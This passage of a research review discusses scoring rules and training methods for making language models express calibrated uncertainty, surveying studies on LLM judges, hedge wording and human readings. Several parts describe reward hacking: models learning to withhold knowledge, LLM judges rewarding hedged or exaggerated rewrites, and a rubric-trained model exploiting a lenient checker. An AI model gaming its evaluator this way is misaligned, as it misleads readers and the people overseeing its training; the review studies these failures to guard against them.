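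Suppose the student knows that the base case is correct and the prior is again 80%. The model reads 10% of clear statements as their opposite, but leaves the prior unchanged when the student says nothing. Let the score be 1 minus the squared error, which is the Brier score flipped so that higher is better. Stating the truth then scores 0.9 on average, while saying nothing scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Training on this score can therefore teach the student to withhold what it knows, even though the model reads 90% of clear statements correctly.

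The quality of the reading also mattered in practice. In two algorithms classes, one version of Wu and Hartline's score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the instructor's scores when GPT-4 did the reading. With the older GPT-3.5, the correlation fell to 0.18 in one class and 0.11 in the other. Each class had fewer than 25 students, so these figures are rough.

### Choosing the proper rule closest to human scores

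A scoring rule can be proper but useless, such as one that gives every review the same score, which removes any gain from lying but also any gain from doing the work. Lu and colleagues search among proper rules for the one that best matches the scores people give.

For each point *i*, their rule has six adjustable numbers *S*ᵢ(*r*, *θ*), one for each combination of the student's report *r* (agree, disagree or silent) and the truth *θ* (1 or 0). The total score is the sum over points. With *s* as the instructor's score for the review and *p*ᵢ as the prior, they minimize the average of

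(Σ *S*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *θ*ᵢ) − *s*)²

under three constraints, the first two of which hold for every point and every report *r*:

- *S*ᵢ(*θ*, *θ*) ≥ *S*ᵢ(*r*, *θ*), so a student who knows the truth does best by stating it.
- *p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(silent, 1) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*S*ᵢ(silent, 0) ≥ *p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(*r*, 1) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*S*ᵢ(*r*, 0), so a student who knows nothing does best by staying silent.
- The total always lies between 0 and 1.

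The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so the problem is convex and gradient descent can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

The data were 516 peer reviews from 22 assignments in two algorithms classes, each with an instructor's score from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 models did the reading:

| Score | Squared error | Correlation with instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned rule | 1.73 | 0.72 |
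| Same score for every review | 3.74 | – |
| V-shaped rule, averaged over points | 9.54 | 0.29 |

The aligned rule's scores are typically off by about 1.3 out of 10. The V-shaped rule's error is large partly because nobody fitted it to the instructor's scale, so the correlations are a fairer comparison. The aligned rule could also be overfitted, since an assignment's 10 to 12 points give it 60 to 72 adjustable numbers, while an assignment has only about 23 reviews on average. A close fit means little unless it also holds for reviews left out of the fitting.

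The fitted numbers show what the instructor cared about. In one assignment, remarks about correctness affected the score a lot, while remarks about clarity hardly affected it. LoVeC gives every sentence in a long answer equal weight. A similar rule fitted to readers' judgements could give more weight to the claims readers care about, without rewarding exaggeration.

### Which scores resist strategic writing

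Researchers usually judge an automatic score by how well it correlates with human ratings. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, call this statistical alignment. They add a second requirement, strategic alignment, which means that a score should fall when a text loses information and should not rise when someone rewrites the text without adding information.

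They tested this on seven sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, each with reference texts for comparison. To degrade a text, they deleted every other sentence, for example, or replaced the text with one about a different task. To manipulate a text, they polished its style, added filler, made its opinions more positive or negative, hedged every claim, or exaggerated every claim.

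The score that did best overall is computed by splitting the reference into claims and having a language model judge whether the text supports each one. The score is the fraction of these claims that the text supports, minus the fraction it supports of claims from unrelated references. A text that supports six of the eight claims in its own reference and one of eight unrelated claims scores 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Generic remarks gain nothing, because they support both kinds of claim equally. The design is based on a theorem of information theory, which states that rewriting a text without learning anything new about its subject can't increase the information it shares with the reference.

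The table averages the rank correlations over the four datasets with numerical human ratings. GEM, an older score, measures how much a text helps a language model predict the words of the reference:

| Score | Correlation with people | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
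| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Shared information, whole text | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| Shared information, claim by claim | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |

The models that judged texts directly agreed best with people but were the easiest to manipulate. On all five datasets where Xu and colleagues tried hedging every claim in a text, all four judges scored the hedged texts higher. They nearly always scored texts higher when every claim was exaggerated, too. Some of the increase may come from the polish that a model adds whenever it rewrites a text, but such a judge would still be a poor guide for teaching a writer when to hedge. Claude Haiku 4.5 also read the texts for both shared-information scores, so those scores resist manipulation because of how they use the model.

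The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because a score passes a manipulation test if it shows no statistically significant rise, and a noisy or insensitive score can do that easily. The whole-text score passed all 30 of these tests but missed 15 of the 37 degradations. The claim-by-claim score is more convincing because it did well on both the manipulation tests and the degradations.

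### What carries over to training a writer

Xu and colleagues prove that if the score is off by at most ε on average for any kind of rewriting, then no rewriting can raise the average score by more than 2ε. At worst, the reader underrates the honest text by ε and overrates the manipulated text by ε.

The limit depends on the reader's worst error over any text the writer might produce. Reinforcement learning searches for texts that the reader overrates, so a low error rate on ordinary text is weak evidence that the worst error is small. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of rewrites, and they call for tests in which an adversary searches for new ones. Band and colleagues' safeguards, such as the penalty for drift, restrict the search but don't limit the error.

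Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give an example of what such a search can find in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, with a second model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, one checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria. Of the criteria that this checker newly marked as met at each checkpoint, all three panel models rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

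The checkers typically gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied a claim, or made a remark on roughly the right topic. A stronger checker couldn't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Band and colleagues' reward similarly ignores claims that no question covers.

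The proofs also assume that the writer can't influence the answer key. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, limits how much honesty's advantage can shrink when it can. If a text can shift the probabilities of the verdict it is scored against by at most ε, and the verdict can change the score by at most *L*, the advantage shrinks by at most 2*L*ε. The result requires a bounded score, so it doesn't cover a log score without a floor. With Band and colleagues' floor of 0.0001, *L* is 9.21, and a shift of one percentage point could reduce the advantage by up to 0.18. That is more than the candid writer's 0.06 lead over the one that always conveyed 75% in the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar questions.

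Band and colleagues avoid this problem because their quiz answers are fixed in advance. LoVeC is more vulnerable to it because its fact-checker reads the sentences it grades, so persuasive wording might change the grade.

There is some evidence that a score proven to favor honest answers can work in training. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) rewarded answers for helping a small language model predict other models' answers, without using an answer key. They first finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. The proof assumes that the models share the same background beliefs, or that there are many models with varied beliefs, and it doesn't cover collusion. Qiu and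 colleagues also fixed the pairs before training, so the model being trained couldn't find weaknesses in the scorer by trying new answers as it learned.

In Band and colleagues' method, a writer's knowledge limits its average log score. This limit is the counterpart of Wu and Hartline's theorem about uninformed students, and it holds if the reader relies only on the text and assigns probabilities that add up to 1. A writer's knowledge doesn't limit its score on a checklist in this way, because every criterion wrongly marked as met adds to the reward.

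However, the surrogate reader may not rely only on the text. The part that assigns probabilities started as a copy of the writer, so it may contain some trivia knowledge, and wording that led it to use this knowledge would give the writer an undeserved reward.

Even below the ceiling, the writer adapts to the reader's misunderstandings. Suppose the reader takes "probably" to mean 90% and "maybe" to mean 60%, and the writer is 60% sure of one of two answers. "Probably" scores −0.98 on average and "maybe" scores −0.67, the highest average any wording can get. The writer learns to use "maybe", and a person who takes "maybe" to mean 40% will believe the other answer is more likely.

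## Which reader to train for, and how people interpret uncertain wording

A writer learns one reader's understanding of words, but real texts have many readers, who may take different probabilities from the same word.

Suppose a claim is true 75% of the time and the writer calls it "likely". Half the readers take this to mean 60% and the other half take it to mean 90%. This calculation is an illustration, not a result from any of the studies:

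| Wording | Probability the reader takes from it | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely", first half of readers | 60% | −0.61 |
| "Likely", second half | 90% | −0.65 |
| "Likely", average of both halves | 60% or 90% | −0.63 |
| "75%", read literally | 75% | −0.56 |

The average reading of "likely" is exactly right, but the word still scores 0.07 worse than the number. The Brier score shows why. If the claim is true with probability *p*, and the readers' probabilities have mean *m* and variance *v*, the expected Brier score is

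*p*(1 − *p*) + (*m* − *p*)² + *v*

A writer can remove the second term by choosing a word that readers interpret correctly on average, but the third term remains as long as readers disagree about what the word means.

A simulated reader can hide this penalty. If it always interpreted "likely" as 75%, the average human reading, the word would score −0.56, the same as stating "75%", and training would not favor the number. To reward clear wording, training would have to use simulated readers that vary in their interpretations as people do, for example by drawing a new human reading of "likely" each time the word appears.

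Band and colleagues' writer model often uses percentages, which suit a mixed audience if people take them literally. Some disagreement about what they mean would be tolerable. If half the readers took "75%" as 65% and half as 85%, the expected score would be −0.59, still better than −0.63 for "likely".

### How people rate hedged sentences

Even the published tables of what phrases mean disagree. Wallsten's table, which Claude used to score Band and colleagues' biographies, gives single values. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use ranges informed by a 2022 meta-analysis of how people match words to numbers:

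| Phrase | Table used by Band and colleagues | Table used by Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 20–30% |
| Possible | 30% | 40–55% |
| Likely | 75% | 55–70% |

For all four phrases, the first table's value lies outside the second table's range.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* collected ratings of whole sentences. Four commercial models wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and five crowdworkers rated how confident each of 10,000 sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated a normal range for each level from the ratings of workers who had followed the instructions carefully. They dropped every rating outside that range, which left only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They then dropped sentences with fewer than three ratings left, and 1,622 sentences remained.

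Some of the dropped ratings were plainly careless, such as 100 for a refusal to answer. But the filter also removes people who sincerely read a phrase in an unusual way, so the remaining ratings understate how much readers disagree. The researchers acknowledge that readings vary, and say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple".

The survey can also be used to test simulated readers. When GPT-5 rated how confident each sentence sounded, its ratings typically differed from the average human rating by about 14 points. A much smaller model trained on human ratings from the same survey was off by about 7. A small model trained on human ratings could therefore simulate readers better than a large prompted model, at least for predicting the average rating. Both models would be less accurate at predicting individual readers' ratings.

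Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, recorded the disagreement instead of filtering most of it out. They used 80 AI answers in each of seven languages. For each answer, 7 to 10 native speakers gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to assign it. In English, these two figures were 23 percentage points apart on average, so even a single reader interprets a phrase as a range of probabilities.

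Sharp splits between readers were less common. For 89% of the sentences, the ranges formed one continuous block. In English, only three of the 80 sentences divided people into separate groups with at least two people in the smaller one, including "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct". In Japanese, eight sentences did, some of which contained two hedges, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a". The two groups of readers in the opening example are therefore an extreme case. If one group took "likely" to mean 65% and the other 85%, its penalty would be 0.03 higher than the number's, instead of 0.07 higher.

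Italian and Hindi speakers inferred more confidence from the least certain answers than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers inferred less from the most certain ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so part of these differences may come from the phrases it used. Either way, a simulated reader fitted to English ratings could wrongly predict how Japanese readers will interpret a Japanese text.

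In the same study, Terranova and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models' stated percentages may have been easier to interpret than their hedges, but they were less well calibrated than the hedges, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and the models' internal probabilities. Training on a proper score can improve a model's percentages, but it can't resolve people's disagreement about what "likely" means.

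### How models choose and use the words

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how language models put a known probability into words. They gave nine models 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood or a case of cancer. The models had to summarize the estimates with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and choose one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was.

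The main score, from 0 to 1, measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers and penalizes models that leave phrases unused. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's choices differed from published expert definitions of the phrases by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models.

No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the prediction. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", even when the prompt stated how concentrated the estimates were. The result depends partly on the measure, since GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers used the variance of the estimates instead.

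This weakness matters little to a reader who only has to forecast one answer, because a 70% forecast has the same expected log score whether the estimate behind it is firm or shaky. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to look for more evidence before acting. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested no human readers, so agreement with expert definitions doesn't show how the public would understand GPT-5.4's choices.

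Regular users can adjust to a model's unusual use of "probably" only if the model uses the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested the consistency of 13 models' hedges on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it. They measured confidence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict the sentence.

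Predicting a model's confidence from a hedge's average gave average errors between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on different sets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between sets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A regular user could therefore learn that the model is less sure when it hedges, but could not reliably learn which of its hedges are stronger.

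### Fitting hedges to human readings

Eikema and colleagues train a model to use hedges with fixed meanings. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, takes the meanings from the phrase table described above:

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. The confidence in an answer is the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. The table supplies a hedge for that confidence, and a second model works it into the sentence.
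4. Finetuning teaches the original model to write the hedged answers directly.

The method needs no answer key. Eikema and colleagues tested it on PopQA, a question set that includes many questions about little-known people and works. Their score is 1 if the wording always matches the model's confidence and about 0.5 if the two are unrelated. For OLMo 2 13B, an open model, the method raised the score from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting the model to hedge gave only 0.58. Accuracy fell slightly with the method, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

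A version that predicted a number instead of choosing a phrase scored 0.81, and one trained with a different set of phrases scored 0.80. The researchers gave the judging model the new phrases too, so the second result shows that the model can learn either set, but not that people understand both equally well.

Some of the resulting answers would be awkward to use. On PopQA, the trained model described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sample reads, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The reader learns who probably did not direct the film but gets no alternative, whereas Band and colleagues' writer often lists several candidates. "Impossible" is also a risky label for anything up to 10% confidence, because a reader who takes it literally will give the answer no chance.

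Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, the editing system from Yeh and colleagues, represents each hedge as a distribution of readings instead of a single value. The mean measures how confident the phrase sounds, and the spread measures how much readers disagree.

To build this lexicon, a model wrote 20 sentences with each phrase about things nobody could check, such as "It rains tomorrow." Three small language models then rated every sentence three times, for up to 180 ratings per phrase. No people rated the phrases directly, but the rating prompt included human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* The models' ratings of that survey's sentences had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings.

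The system corrects the mean confidence μ of an answer with the formula

μ′ = σ(*w* × logit(μ) + *b*)

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, and σ turns it back. *w* and *b* are fitted on questions with known answers. The system then shortlists the 30 phrases whose means are closest to the target's and gives the rewriting model the five whose distributions best match the target distribution. When Yeh and colleagues left out the lexicon and gave the rewriting model only the target distribution, the wording matched the target less closely.

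The correction also worked on other kinds of questions. When it was fitted on one set of questions and tested on another, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the starting signal, it lowered ECE by about 30% to 62%.

Yeh and colleagues leave the spread unchanged because they see no natural target for it, but the two-reader example suggests making it as small as possible. If two phrases have the same correct mean, the one readers agree on has the better expected score, yet this system would choose the more ambiguous phrase if the answer's original wording was ambiguous. The results also come from the three models that rated the lexicon, so they don't show whether the rewritten answers help people.

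### Matching the model's belief or the facts

Eikema and colleagues aim for *faithfulness*, meaning that the wording matches the model's own belief, whereas calibration compares the wording with the facts. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 95% of its samples, and answers like this are right 65% of the time. Under their phrase table, a faithful writer would say "certain" and a calibrated one would say "likely". A reader who was 95% sure of the answer would have an expected log score of −1.08, compared with −0.65 for one who was 65% sure.

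Eikema and colleagues argue that earlier training should make a model accurate, and that its hedges should reveal what it already believes. They warn that training against an answer key adds new knowledge about the task and may discard those beliefs. This faithfulness is useful where no answer key exists, and for researchers who want to know what a model believes. Eikema and colleagues accept that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong. A doctor choosing a treatment needs calibration, because the outcome depends on the patient's condition, not on what the model believes about it.

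The two aims coincide if the model's sampled answers are themselves calibrated. Models with only their initial training on text come fairly close. But Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, generally made both internal probabilities and agreement among samples less calibrated. Eikema and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models. Band and colleagues' method first uses summary distillation for faithfulness, basing confidence on how often a claim recurs across samples, and then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the wording to the facts.

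Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently. Their Faithfulness Divergence measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right, so it compares the wording with the facts. It gives more weight to surprise when readers agree closely. They say that it is not a proper scoring rule and is not meant for training, and a calculation with their formula supports this. When readers agree almost perfectly, a claim that is true 75% of the time scores best on average when its wording conveys about 63%. A writer trained on this measure would learn to understate its confidence.

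### Readers who know the subject and readers who skim

Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore their own knowledge, but most people combine it with what they read. Suppose a reader is already 75% sure of one of two answers, and a text also gives that answer a 75% chance. If the writer and the reader relied on independent evidence, and the answers started out equally likely, the reader should multiply the two 3-to-1 odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. If both relied on the same newspaper article, the text adds nothing and the reader should stay at 75%. The reader can't tell which case applies from the percentage alone, so a writer for this audience should also say where its information comes from.

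A reader's prior knowledge also limits how much a text can help. Someone who already assigns 95% probability to the correct answer can improve their log score by at most 0.05, while someone who assigns it 10% can gain up to 2.30. Training with knowledgeable readers would therefore put most weight on questions they get wrong. This training would require simulated readers with roughly the same knowledge as the intended audience, but language models tend to answer trivia questions far better than most people do.

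Readers who skim may miss the hedge. Suppose a paragraph states an answer flatly in its first sentence and says only at the end that it is 75% likely. If a fifth of the readers stop after the first sentence and come away 99% sure, the average log score is −0.68, worse than the score for "likely" in the two-reader example. The writer can avoid this by putting the percentage next to the claim. Training could encourage this placement by sometimes showing the surrogate reader only the first sentence, though none of the systems described above does so.

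### Predicting whether a reader will decide correctly

CalibRAG, the retrieval system in *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation*, predicts whether a user will answer a question correctly after reading guidance based on a particular document.

To create training data, the system retrieves 20 documents for each request. A model writes guidance from each document, and a simulated user reads the guidance and answers the question ten times. The system then trains a predictor to estimate the share of correct answers, using the log score. The predictor takes only the request and the document as input, so it can rank documents before any guidance is written. This helps because the document a search engine ranks first is often not the most helpful one. The paper reports better calibration and accuracy than the methods it compared.

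The predictor also accounts for the type of user through the simulated user's sampling temperature, which controls how random that user's answers are. A low temperature represents a cautious user, and a high one represents a user who wants to explore alternatives. This is a crude substitute for attitudes to risk, because a higher temperature makes the answers more erratic, whereas a cautious person might believe the same forecast as a bold one and only require a higher probability before acting.

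Training may also not match use because, as the paper describes it, the simulated user sees only the question and the guidance when the training targets are made, while real users also see the predicted confidence. A low predicted confidence could lead them to reject the guidance and rely on their own knowledge, which would change the success rate it was meant to predict.

Writers that could predict their readers' success might not need a separate predictor. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, tested whether four small models could do this: three versions of Qwen3 and one of Llama 3. Each model summarized a reading-comprehension passage in a note of at most 32 words. It then chose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as its forecast of how many readers out of 100 would answer a multiple-choice question correctly from the note alone. The same model then acted as the reader.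 The test used 240 passages in all.

At first, the Qwen3 forecasts were no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.49, partly because of how they were scored. The prompt quoted the question along with its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models started by answering that question. The scoring program used only the probabilities of the five permitted numbers and rescaled them into a forecast, even though they were close to zero.

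Guo and colleagues fixed this by starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The average AUROC rose to 0.62, so the models could predict which notes would work somewhat better than chance. Their probabilities were still poor, with a Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Predicting a human reader would probably be harder, since here the writer and the reader were the same model. With models like these, a training method would do better to test each text on a reader than to rely on the writer's prediction.
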